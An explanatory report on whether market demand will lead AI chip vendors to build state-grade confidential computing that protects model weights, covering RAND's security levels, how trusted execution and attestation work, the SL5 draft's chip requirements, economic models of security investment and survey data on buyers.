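# Whether commercial demand will lead chip vendors to build state-grade security

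## What state-grade chip security and confidential computing are

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques for protecting data while a computer processes it. The computation runs inside an isolated part of the processor, the trusted execution environment (TEE), which the machine's operator cannot look into. The hardware also signs a statement identifying the device and software handling the data. Arm, Intel and AMD built versions of this into ordinary processors between 2004 and 2017. Nvidia brought it to AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, in 2023, according to the blogger elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

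State-grade security means far stronger protection, enough to plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. Cloud customers and AI developers already ask chip companies for confidential computing. It is unclear whether their demand gives the companies enough reason to build state-grade chips, or whether governments will have to require such chips or pay for them.

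### Why weights are worth stealing, and why the chip matters

A trained AI model is, in practice, a large file of learned numbers called weights, and whoever copies the file has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). A thief therefore avoids nearly all of these costs, and can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

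Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets, because they run to terabytes and few people need to read them directly. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on a developer close to automating its own AI research. It argues that, at that stage, a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company and less from serving customers.

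A developer can encrypt a model's weights on disk and while they cross a network, but not while the model runs, because the accelerator needs their true values to multiply them by the user's input. The largest models of 2025 have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers, is not yet practical at that scale, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the AI security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The weights therefore sit unencrypted in the memory of a machine that often belongs to somebody else. On an ordinary server, the operating system and the cloud company's administrative tools can read that memory, and so can anyone who has broken into either.

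### Five levels of attacker and defence

RAND sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined a security level (SL1 to SL5) for each, the protection needed to stop that category of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research secrets, reprints the definitions in full.

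| Level | Attacker | People | Time and budget for one operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited security skills | Several days, up to $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One broadly capable hacker | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months, up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
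| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the few operations those states care about most.

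The dollar figures probably make defenses look stronger than they are. RAND points out that a state with a stock of unpublished software flaws and planted access pays much less for its next operation than it would cost to build those capabilities from nothing. An attack that looks too expensive when priced from scratch may therefore be cheap for such a state.

The levels are based on judgement, mostly that of the 32 experts RAND interviewed. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve this level.

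Besides chip security, RAND's SL5 benchmark includes guards, supervised access for everyone, an isolated network for stored weights and eight independent layers of security. State-grade chip security means the protections that the chip itself must provide, which guards and firewalls cannot supply.

### How confidential computing works, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three parties who do not trust one another: the developer who owns the weights, the customer who owns the prompts, and the cloud company that owns the machine. The two organizations assume that an attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the host computer, its network and its storage.

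The manufacturer writes a secret key into each chip at the factory. The part of the chip that holds this key is called the root of trust, and the other security checks depend on it. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware (the low-level code that runs its own functions) carries the manufacturer's signature. It also measures the software that loads, which means computing a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.

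The hardware then isolates a region of memory so that neither the host's operating system nor its hypervisor, the software that divides one server among several customers, can read it. It also switches off breakpoints, traces and performance counters, which an operator could otherwise use to observe the computation.

The TEE must then show a remote party that all this has happened. It creates a new key pair, keeps the private key, and puts the public key into a document with the fingerprints. The hardware signs this document using its root of trust, and the signed document is called the attestation.

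The weights can stay encrypted in ordinary cloud storage. A key management system, a separate service that stores keys and enforces rules about their use, holds the decryption key. It checks the signature on the attestation and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved program. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the TEE's public key and sends it back. The host relays the encrypted key but cannot decrypt it, and the weights are first decrypted inside the TEE.

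Large models need many accelerators connected by fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink, and an attacker could eavesdrop on those links. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these links out of their design. Thiergart and colleagues include them, requiring accelerators to verify one another without relying on the host and then encrypt the data they exchange.

A TEE on the main processor alone does not protect a model, because the heavy calculation happens on the accelerator. In the stronger design, the accelerator has its own TEE, which can receive encrypted weights, decrypt them internally and encrypt its output, so the main processor only relays data it cannot read. In the weaker design, the accelerator has no TEE or does not use it, and engineers connect the accelerator to the main processor's TEE. Data then travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this arrangement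 "not airtight".

Even a sound TEE leaves gaps. Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is harmless, so somebody has to audit the source code and check that the running version came from it. The key management system is another weak point. If it sits in the developer's ordinary cloud account, an intruder who steals an administrator's login can rewrite the access rules and decrypt the weights without attacking the chip. For SL4 and SL5, RAND therefore wants the decryption key to be generated inside the TEE and never leave it. An attacker who obtains the private key used to sign attestations can also forge one for a machine that has no protection.

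Confidential computing also aims for less than its name suggests. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body whose definition Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, wants to make reading the protected data "not an economically or logically viable attack" for whoever controls the machine. That is a sensible test when the attacker is a dishonest employee or a criminal gang, but a much less useful one when the attacker is a state with a billion dollars and no need to make a profit.

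### What the SL5 draft asks of the chip

The most specific public account of what state-grade security would demand of an accelerator is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. It is version 0.1, a proposal open to revision, and takes the form of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls. The authors ask for these features on the accelerators that handle the most sensitive weights:

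- An integrated root of trust, with an identity key set in hardware during manufacture, key storage that the host cannot reach, and the ability to attest to remote parties (controls SC-28(3) and IA-3).
- Memory isolation that the accelerator controls. The accelerator decides which regions the host may read, and the host cannot override it even with full administrative rights (SC-49).
- Encryption on every link between chips, strong enough both to hide the data and to reveal any change to it (SC-8(1)).
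- Tamper protection that covers the compute cores and memory as well as the root of trust, because the data lies unencrypted there during computation. The chip might, for instance, erase its secrets on detecting an intrusion. Chip makers must also guard against tampering during design, manufacture and assembly (SR-9 and SR-9(1)).
- Execution integrity, meaning that the accelerator runs only signed code, from the boot process and firmware up to the individual operations that make up an AI workload (SI-7(9), SI-7(10) and SI-7(15)).

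Execution integrity is hard to guarantee because a compromised host limited to approved operations, each harmless by itself, could still call them in an order that leaves the weights in memory it can read. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products have no mechanism against it. One remedy is for the firmware to check that operations arrive in an approved sequence, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC demonstrated. Another is to fuse the operations into a few large programs and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or in combination. A developer could do this without the chip vendor's cooperation, but the software would be more complex. Thiergart and colleagues list as unresolved whether either remedy is feasible for training, fine-tuning and the other jobs a developer runs.

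The draft's list has no separate item for side channels, which are leaks through timing, power draw or electromagnetic emissions. The draft deals with emissions mainly by shielding the building and the racks, and it specifies a reduction of 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. At SL5, RAND adds measures closer to the hardware, including injected noise, deliberate time delays and formal verification (mathematical proof that a design behaves as specified) for key components. State-grade chip security therefore covers somewhat more than the draft's five items.

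All of these features must be in the design before tapeout, when the finished chip design goes to the factory. They take years to develop, so a buyer who first asks for them when the chip goes on sale would have to wait for a later generation.

### Three attackers, three questions

There is no single answer to whether the market will deliver secure chips, because stopping different attackers takes different features, so it is more useful to ask three narrower questions.

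- Will the market deliver protection against a curious or hacked cloud operator? This attacker controls the host's software and can copy anything in storage, but does not open the machine. Isolation, attestation, controlled release of keys and signed code are the defences that matter.
- Will it deliver protection against someone with physical access to the machine? A technician, an intruder or a local official can probe a memory module or the wires between chips, or chill the memory so that it keeps its contents after the power goes off (a cold boot attack). Here the defences are encrypted memory, encrypted links and tamper protection. RAND requires a TEE that resists physical attack already at SL4, whereas commercial threat models, the lists of attacks that products are meant to resist, leave physical attacks out, as Thiergart and colleagues note.
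- Will it deliver protection against a state that can also use side channels and the supply chain? Such an attacker may alter the chip before it ships, and a backdoor planted during manufacture bypasses every other feature on the list. Protection depends partly on how the vendor runs its design offices and chooses its factories, which a customer can hardly inspect.

A state can do everything that the technician and the hacker can do, so a state-grade chip would also protect against the operator. But a chip could protect very well against the operator and still fall far short of state-grade.

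### Who has a stake

Chip vendors, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, decide what goes into the chips they sell, but customer demand can influence them. elsiejang1 reports hearing at an industry workshop in October 2025 that Nvidia had begun research on confidential computing for GPUs because one customer asked for it. A Google representative there said that more demand might get the feature onto the roadmap for TPUs, Google's own accelerators. Both accounts are one attendee's recollections.

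Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, buy accelerators in bulk and also design their own. When they design their own, they build the protections that are supposed to keep them, as cloud operators, from accessing customers' data. Neoclouds, the smaller providers that mainly rent out accelerators, have to take what the vendors offer.

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, own the weights and would lose the most if someone stole them. Several of these labs now use more than one kind of chip. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon accelerators, so its weights are only as safe as the least secure machine that holds a copy.

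Enterprise customers such as banks and hospitals want nobody else to read their prompts, documents and results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the confidentiality of the customer's data and of the model as independent goals, and a system can meet one without the other. Strong enterprise demand could therefore produce good protection for prompts while leaving the model's weights exposed.

Some governments will be the attackers. Others can buy, require or subsidise secure chips, and can lend expertise that no private company has. RAND expected that carrying out every SL5 measure would take help from the national security community.

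## Economic theory: when buyers will pay for security and when they will not

A chip vendor will add a security feature to its next accelerator if it expects to earn more from the feature than it spends on it. In symbols, the feature pays for itself when

p × Q + m × E > F + c × (Q + E) + D

The left side is what the vendor gains, and the right side is what it gives up:

- Q is the number of chips the vendor would sell anyway, and p is the extra price buyers will pay for each one because it has the feature.
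- E is the number of extra chips the feature sells, including sales that a rival would otherwise have won, and m is the vendor's usual profit on a chip.
- F is the fixed engineering cost, the one-time cost of designing and verifying the feature, however many chips the vendor sells.
- c is the added cost per chip: more silicon, more testing, and any loss of speed that makes the chip worth less to its buyer.
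- D is the cost of delay, the profit the vendor loses if work on the feature holds up the launch.

A chip shortage makes new features less worthwhile in this calculation. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, predicts that demand for AI chips will keep exceeding factory capacity in the near term. A vendor that already sells every chip it can make gains almost nothing from attracting more buyers, so E is close to zero. The cost per chip also rises, because a feature that takes up silicon leaves room for fewer chips on each wafer, and the vendor loses the whole profit on every chip it fails to make.

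The cost of a delayed launch can outweigh everything else. Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That is about $1.5 billion a week, or more than $1 billion of gross profit if the platform earns Nvidia's overall margin of 75%. A delay would cost somewhat less than that, since customers would keep buying the older chips and many would wait for the new ones. Still, a vendor has good reason to drop a feature that might delay a launch by even a few weeks.

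The formula has no term for harm to people who neither buy nor sell the chip. If thieves use a stolen model to attack a hospital, the hospital's losses affect the vendor's decision only if a contract, a court or a law passes them back.

### When the harm falls on somebody else

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), a paper that helped found the economics of security, Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His main example was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless until epidemics of fraud hit them. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Anderson concluded that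 problems are likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

He also borrowed the economist Hal Varian's point that a computer owner might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect herself but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers using her machine against Amazon. Economists call such a side effect on third parties an externality. Anderson and Moore report in *Information Security Economics* that Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to coal fires, whose owners do not pay for the smoke, and proposed tradable vulnerability credits like those for carbon.

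The vendor designs an AI chip's protection, but the developer loses the weights if that protection fails. Price can correct this mismatch, because a developer that fears a loss can offer to pay for a more secure chip. However, the developer bears only part of the damage that a stolen model could do. Price cannot correct for the rest, because the future victims of a cyberattack or weapon do not know who they are and so cannot bargain with Nvidia.

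This argument justifies government action only if most of the harm from a theft falls on others rather than the developer, and lawsuits and lost reputation do not shift it back. Gertz and Kilcrease describe legal liability for the misuse of AI as highly uncertain, which suggests that courts do not yet make developers bear much of the harm. Nobody can measure the harm to others directly, so the evidence on its size is mainly expert judgement. The amount that developers and their customers will pay for protection shows only how much of the harm they expect to bear themselves. Spending is also a poor guide to results, since the American banks got more protection for less money.

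### How large the gap could be: the Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a piece of information. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and L the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The firm spends z dollars, which lowers the chance of success to S(z, v). It then chooses z to maximise its expected saving minus its spending:

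[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The best choice is to keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. To get a formula for z, Gordon and Loeb had to assume a shape for S, and one of the two they chose was S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β describe how well money buys security. When β is 1, the best spend is

z* = (√(vαL) − 1)/α

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack on a developer's weights is certain and succeeds 20% of the time without further protection. Spending z on protection lowers this probability to 0.2/(z/$100 million + 1), so the first $100 million halves the risk. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion and society as a whole, including the developer, $50 billion.

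| | Counting only the developer's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the weights are stolen | $2 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss with no spending | $400 million | $10 billion |
| Best spend | $100 million | $900 million |
| Remaining risk of theft | 10% | 2% |
| Expected loss plus spending | $300 million | $1.9 billion |

The developer in this example has a financial reason to stop at $100 million. If it spent $900 million, its spending and remaining expected loss would total $940 million, more than twice what it would expect to lose by spending nothing. But the total cost to everyone, including the developer, is $5.1 billion when it stops at $100 million, compared with $1.9 billion if it spends $900 million.

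The shortfall depends on how much larger the total loss is than the developer's own. If the total loss were $3 billion, the best amount to spend would be about $145 million and the remaining risk about 8%, close to what the developer would choose anyway. The argument for intervention therefore holds only if the outside harm is many times the developer's loss, because the best amount to spend grows only with the square root of the total loss.

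Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both of the shapes they studied, the best spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing. This ceiling is easiest to derive from their second shape, S = v^(αz + 1). There the best spend, as a share of that expected loss, is ln(k)/k, where k = −αvL × ln(v), and this share peaks at 1/e when k equals e (about 2.718). For the shape in the illustration the ceiling is 25%, and the developer's $100 million is exactly at that limit. The ceiling applies to whoever bears the loss, so it does not show that firms spend too little. The shortfall in the table comes entirely from the $48 billion that the developer leaves out.

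Several of the model's assumptions fit chips badly, and some of them probably make the shortfall look smaller than it would be:

- Gordon and Loeb assume that there is no new fixed cost, so that even a small sum buys some security. In the illustration, the developer gains $100 million by spending its best amount. If it first had to pay a fixed cost of $150 million, it would spend nothing and the risk would stay at 20%. Counting everyone's loss, the gain is $8.1 billion, and the same fixed cost would hardly matter.
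- Under their second shape, it can be rational to leave the most exposed information unprotected, because modest spending barely lowers the risk. With the same α and a $2 billion loss, a developer whose attacker would succeed 95% of the time should spend nothing. With $50 billion at stake, the best spend is about $6 billion. A top-priority state operation is the attacker most likely to put a developer in this position.
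- They assume that the firm cannot influence whether anyone attacks. A state chooses its targets, so better protection might persuade it to steal from another developer, which helps the first developer more than it helps the public.
- They assume a firm that is indifferent to risk. A firm that fears ruin would spend more.

The model also excludes catastrophic losses and, according to the paper, was not designed for national or public assets. The $50 billion column applies it outside that scope. The model is useful for showing how a gap between private and public loss leads to a gap in spending, but it provides no evidence that either loss is as large as assumed here.

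### When buyers cannot tell good security from bad

Suppose a bank compares two accelerators that both advertise confidential computing. Only one would survive a serious attack, but the bank cannot tell which. Anderson applied the economist George Akerlof's analysis of used cars to such products. If 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones ("lemons") are worth $1,000 each, and buyers cannot tell them apart, buyers offer the average, $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars refuse to sell, buyers notice that only lemons are on offer, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a vendor that spends money on real protection cannot charge for it if buyers think a cheaper rival offers the same thing.

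Independent testing is the usual remedy, and Anderson explained how it can go wrong. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme for rating secure computers, the government tested products that it would rely on itself. Under the European scheme ITSEC and its successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor chose and paid the testing company, which gave it a reason to look for one that would ask few questions. Anderson had found the Common Criteria approach unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he worked on. Those cases are not a fair sample of all evaluations, but his argument about incentives does not depend on them.

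Unlike the used-car seller in Akerlof's model, who knows whether the car is a lemon, a chip vendor may not even know whether its own product would withstand an attack by a state. Anderson gave the example of a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds thousands, but has probably missed the attacker's. Anderson put the chance that the defender had found it at 10%, though his own figures imply about 1%. Vendors could avoid this problem by making the part that security depends on small enough to check completely, which is the idea behind a chip's root of trust. Anderson doubted that they would do this for whole software platforms, because the restrictions would hinder the developers whose applications attract customers.

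The lemons argument applies best to buyers such as banks and hospitals. It applies less well to a hyperscaler or a frontier lab, which employs its own security engineers and can ask for design documents or pay researchers to attack the chip before buying it. Published attacks also help ordinary buyers, since anyone can read that a product has failed. If buyers and vendors respond to these attacks, the market is working better than Akerlof's analysis suggests. If a broken product keeps its price and its customers, either the buyers cannot judge quality or they care little about the attack.

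### When few buyers need the feature

Anderson noted that the first copy of a chip may cost millions, while later copies cost little. A feature's price therefore depends heavily on how many chips share its development cost. A hypothetical $300 million engineering bill would add $50 per chip if spread over six million chips, but $10,000 per chip if spread over only the 30,000 that hold a developer's most sensitive weights. If only a few buyers worry about a state opening the machine and probing its memory, they may be unwilling to pay for the protection alone.

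For Nvidia, this argument is weaker than it looks. Tom's Hardware reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so $300 million is less than half a day's profit. That sum would be a much larger burden for a small chip designer. Other costs matter more to Nvidia. Buyers who have no use for the feature would still pay for the extra silicon and get a slower chip, and a delay would cost Nvidia far more than the engineers do. Whether state-grade features would slow the chip or delay its release would have to be measured.

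A vendor can also charge different customers different prices. Anderson argued that much of what looks like technical design in computing exists to separate customers who will pay more from those who will not. Nvidia could put the security feature in every chip and charge only those who switch it on, recovering the engineering cost from a minority of customers. But it would then have a reason to keep the cheap version poor. Anderson quoted the nineteenth-century French economist Jules Dupuit, who explained that railways left third-class carriages without roofs to keep passengers who could afford second class from travelling third. Premium pricing might pay for a secure chip and still leave most of the world's accelerators running with the protection off.

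### Why a few large buyers might be enough

All these arguments are strongest when there are many small buyers, but the market for AI accelerators has a few very large ones. Fortune (2025) reported that two unnamed customers made up 39% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter. In the quarter to October 2026, three direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11%, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). A customer with an 11% share was spending nearly $13 billion a quarter. A 2.5% premium on those purchases would cover $300 million in engineering costs within three months. Such a buyer can write a security feature into its contract, so the vendor does not have to guess whether anyone will pay for it.

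These figures overstate the power of the companies that actually use the chips. Libnanews points out that a direct customer may be a server builder that passes the chips on to several others. Hyperscalers accounted for 69% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2025, according to the company's *Revenue by Market Platform*, and 56% a year later, according to subsequent results. Hyperscalers also do not own all the model weights on their machines. Some of the protection a cloud company asks Nvidia for would protect its customers from the cloud company itself, so it will push for that protection only as hard as those customers push.

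To bargain, a buyer also needs another supplier it could use. By the end of 2025, designers other than Nvidia had about a third of the market, according to Epoch AI data cited by Gertz and Kilcrease. A buyer can threaten to move some of its orders, but the threat is weak while it is queueing for every chip it can get. Buyers may also wait for one another to pay. If Nvidia builds a security feature for Microsoft, Amazon gets it too, so each has a reason to let the other pay first. A buyer whose own benefit exceeds the whole cost would pay anyway. Nvidia's research on confidential GPUs may have begun this way, at one customer's request.

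Frontier labs may be that kind of buyer, because they lose a great deal themselves when somebody steals their weights. In the Gordon–Loeb illustration, a developer that bore $40 billion of the $50 billion loss would choose to spend about $800 million, nearly as much as the public would want. *American AI Exports Program Comments* (Jang, 2025), submitted to the US Commerce Department, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each called for confidential computing on accelerators. The labs' statements show that they see a threat, but not how much they would pay to remove it.

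A lab may lose less from the theft of its model weights than it first appears. Gertz and Kilcrease estimate that a leading model keeps its commercial edge for only a few months before better models appear, along with freely downloadable ones of similar quality. A spy agency that steals weights may use them quietly and never take a customer from the lab. The lab also competes with rivals that may not pay for the same protection. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that safety guardrails already take 5% to 16% of the computing cost of running leading models, and they expect companies to resist such costs more when competitors avoid them. However, the quick arrival of similar free models also reduces the harm to the public, since few people would steal something they could soon download. The gap between private and public loss is therefore widest for dangerous abilities that free models do not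 yet have, and for models that a lab keeps for its own use, which have no outside customers to demand protection.

Hyperscalers that design their own chips avoid much of the bargaining between vendor and buyer. Google makes accelerators, runs the data centres and trains the Gemini models, so the team that pays for a security feature and the team that benefits belong to one company. Google also knows as much as anyone can about how secure its chips are. Yet one piece of evidence suggests that these advantages did not bring strong protection early. Google DeepMind's safety framework of May 2024 listed TPUs with confidential computing among the protections for its most capable models, but the feature was apparently still missing from the TPU roadmap in October 2025. Google may have felt that it could control its own staff and buildings by other means, which would make a chip that locks out its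 operator less valuable to it. Even a company that makes, runs and uses its own chips does not bear the public's share of the loss from a security failure.

The remaining argument for the market is that a feature built for one buyer can protect everyone. A second chip design is expensive, so a vendor that builds a protection for its largest customer will probably put it in every chip of that generation, and smaller buyers will get it for little or nothing. The same holds if the largest customer is a government. Gertz and Kilcrease expect governments to take more account of catastrophic risks than any other buyer does, and note that government purchasing rules can become industry standards. But vendors decide on each feature separately, so this produces state-grade chips only if a buyer with enough purchasing power asks for state-grade features. Nearly every customer who rents a machine wants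 isolation from the cloud operator's software, so the vendor can spread its cost over many sales. Far fewer buyers care about tamper protection for the whole chip or defences against side channels, and a vendor can sell a good confidential-computing product without them.

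## What buyers of AI computing ask for and use

Chip vendors get many requests for confidential computing. It is harder to find out whether customers pay for it and turn it on, and whether any of them want protection against a state.

### The most widely quoted survey

*Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports that 75% of organisations already use confidential computing, based on a July 2025 survey of 600 people by the market research firm IDC. The Confidential Computing Consortium, which promotes the technology, sponsored the paper.

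The respondents were managers or more senior staff at organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees in Canada, China, France, Germany, India, the UK and the US. All help to specify or develop systems that handle confidential or regulated data. IDC gave them a definition of confidential computing and asked which option "best represents your organization's adoption stage of this technology". Of the respondents, 18% chose production use, 57% a pilot or test, 19% a plan to deploy within 24 months, and 6% no plans. The 75% combines the first two groups, so about three in four of the organisations included as users are still testing.

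IDC also asked about the main challenges or risks, and 84.5% of respondents named checking attestation. Others were "niche technology with limited proof points" (78%), a lack of skilled staff (75%), cloud companies' inconsistent approaches, which lock customers in (68%), and a lack of standards (62%). Only 21% mentioned slower computing. The Linux Foundation's *New Study Finds Confidential Computing Emerging as a Strategic Imperative* nevertheless presents the same survey as a sign that the technology has moved from niche to mainstream.

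Several answers in IDC's sponsored survey look doubtful for reasons other than the sponsorship. In France, 89% of respondents said their organisation was using or testing confidential computing, but only 73% said they were familiar with it. A third of the whole sample, and 58% of government respondents, said they were using or considering fully homomorphic encryption, which is still too slow for most purposes. IDC also listed Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as an alternative to confidential computing, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic count it as a form of confidential computing.

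In a survey of 600 people, 77% said that DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, made them more likely to consider confidential computing. But only 165 respondents were in France or Germany, the two EU countries in the survey, and only 100 across all countries worked in finance. Most of those who cited the law therefore probably work for organisations that it does not directly bind.

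The sample also leaves out organisations that handle little sensitive data, so the 75% figure does not apply to organisations in general. The survey is better evidence of which obstacles people notice and how sectors differ. None of its seven findings covers what respondents would pay or separates AI accelerators from ordinary processors, where the technology is older and more common.

### From interest to use

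Confidential GPUs are becoming easier to rent. According to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026), Google offers them in all its cloud regions, using a smaller GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell family. The service is in preview, the stage before general release. Microsoft also offers confidential Nvidia GPUs on its Azure cloud.

Confidential computing has been slower to reach the linked GPUs that large models need. In March 2026 the cloud provider Corvex claimed to be among the first companies with a production-ready version on Nvidia's HGX B200 servers, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*. Nvidia had announced Blackwell, the B200's GPU generation, two years earlier.

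Apple is probably the most important named customer. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, and Apple has extended it from its own data centres to Google's. Nvidia says the service in Google's data centres runs on Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing, so that nobody, including the people who built the system, can read a user's conversations. Apple uses privacy to sell its products to hundreds of millions of people, so it has an unusually strong commercial reason to insist on this protection.

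Three numbers would show how much demand is behind examples like this one: the extra price of a confidential GPU, the share of customers who switch the feature on, and the share who check the attestation themselves. Nvidia's product page names customers but gives none of these numbers, so anyone outside the companies can only guess at p, the extra price in the earlier formula for when a feature pays for itself. Without that price, the share of customers who switch the feature on would prove little, because customers may use a free feature they would never have paid for.

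The third number matters because a customer who never checks the attestation is relying on the operator's word that the protection is on. To check an attestation, the customer or a service acting for them must verify the signatures and the chain of certificates behind them, confirm that the manufacturer has not revoked any of those certificates, and make sure that the attestation is new rather than a recording of an old one. For AI, they must usually do this for both the main processor and the GPU. The 84.5% in IDC's survey is the share of respondents who find attestation difficult, and doesn't measure how many do it. Bues advises organisations to use independent attestation services, and Google's cloud now supports one from Intel.

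The tools for protecting weights this way are also new. In September 2026 the confidential-computing company Opaque released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that lets a developer set the conditions under which a remote machine may decrypt its weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a public test suite of 91 cases, all of which use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Opaque says it ran the full exchange on an Nvidia H100, but a developer would have to repeat that test on its own machines.

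elsiejang1 recalls that Nvidia's engineers wrote in 2023 that they expected all computing to be confidential within a few years. In 2025, 18% of a sample chosen for its contact with sensitive data were using confidential computing in production, on any kind of processor.

### Which attacker each buyer fears

IDC's results by sector show what regulated organisations want protection from. The last four rows of the table give the share of respondents who called each issue a "top priority".

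| | Finance | Healthcare | Government | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing in production | 37% | 29% | 21% | 8% |
| Piloting or testing it | 58% | 64% | 73% | 48% |
| Securing workloads from outside attackers | 89% | 83% | 87% | 41% |
| Keeping workloads private from the cloud provider | 68% | 69% | 81% | 28% |
| Meeting data sovereignty requirements | 68% | 70% | 75% | 8% |
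| General security of AI systems, including against model theft | 17% | 12% | 9% | 11% |

Small differences between these figures mean little. For privacy from the cloud provider, Bues gives 45% overall in the text and 55% in the appendix, and an average of the sectors weighted by size is about 50%. But the gap between the last row and the rows above it is far too large to come from such errors. These buyers care about their own data and hardly at all about model weights, as one would expect, since few of them own a valuable model.

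IDC also asked which threats respondents needed to prepare for better. The top answers were remote attackers (87%), ransomware (85%), malicious insiders (83%) and the cloud provider's own administrators (81%). The list included neither states nor attackers who physically open the machine. Bues mentions physical attacks only in advice to choose providers with good physical security.

"Sovereign cloud" customers come closest to treating a state as a threat. They want their data to stay within their own country's jurisdiction, and they worry that a foreign court could order a foreign cloud company to hand it over. Confidential computing helps because it prevents the cloud company from reading the data, so the company has nothing useful to hand over. It helps less if the foreign government pressures the chip maker, which controls the keys that make attestation trustworthy. A German ministry renting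 American chips would still depend on the American chip maker, even if a German company ran the data centre.

Buyers who worry more than that often avoid shared computing. In an October 2024 IDC survey of government buyers, cited by Bues, 34% had moved some work from the public cloud back to their own buildings within a year. A third of those gave privacy, compliance or regulation as a main reason. The American defence contractor Northrop Grumman runs freely available models on servers with no outside network connection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. An organisation that controls the building has less need for a chip that protects it from the building's owner. Some of the customers most likely to fear a state may therefore add little to demand for state-grade chips.

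Other companies worry about what the AI developer itself will do with their data. In June 2026, Anthropic changed its rules so that it could retain customers' data when they use its Fable model. It says it does this only to detect misuse. Tom's Hardware reports that a large American utility then dropped its plan to test Fable because Anthropic would not commit to never retaining its data. The drug company Novo Nordisk still uses Anthropic's models but bars them from its proprietary data, and the telecoms company C Spire relies on contracts that forbid training on its information.

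Confidential computing could address part of this worry. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service designed so that neither the cloud company nor Cohere, which makes the model and runs the service, can read a customer's prompts. But a developer that wants to look for misuse cannot easily promise this, and most of the customers in the Tom's Hardware report used contracts, bans and separate servers instead.

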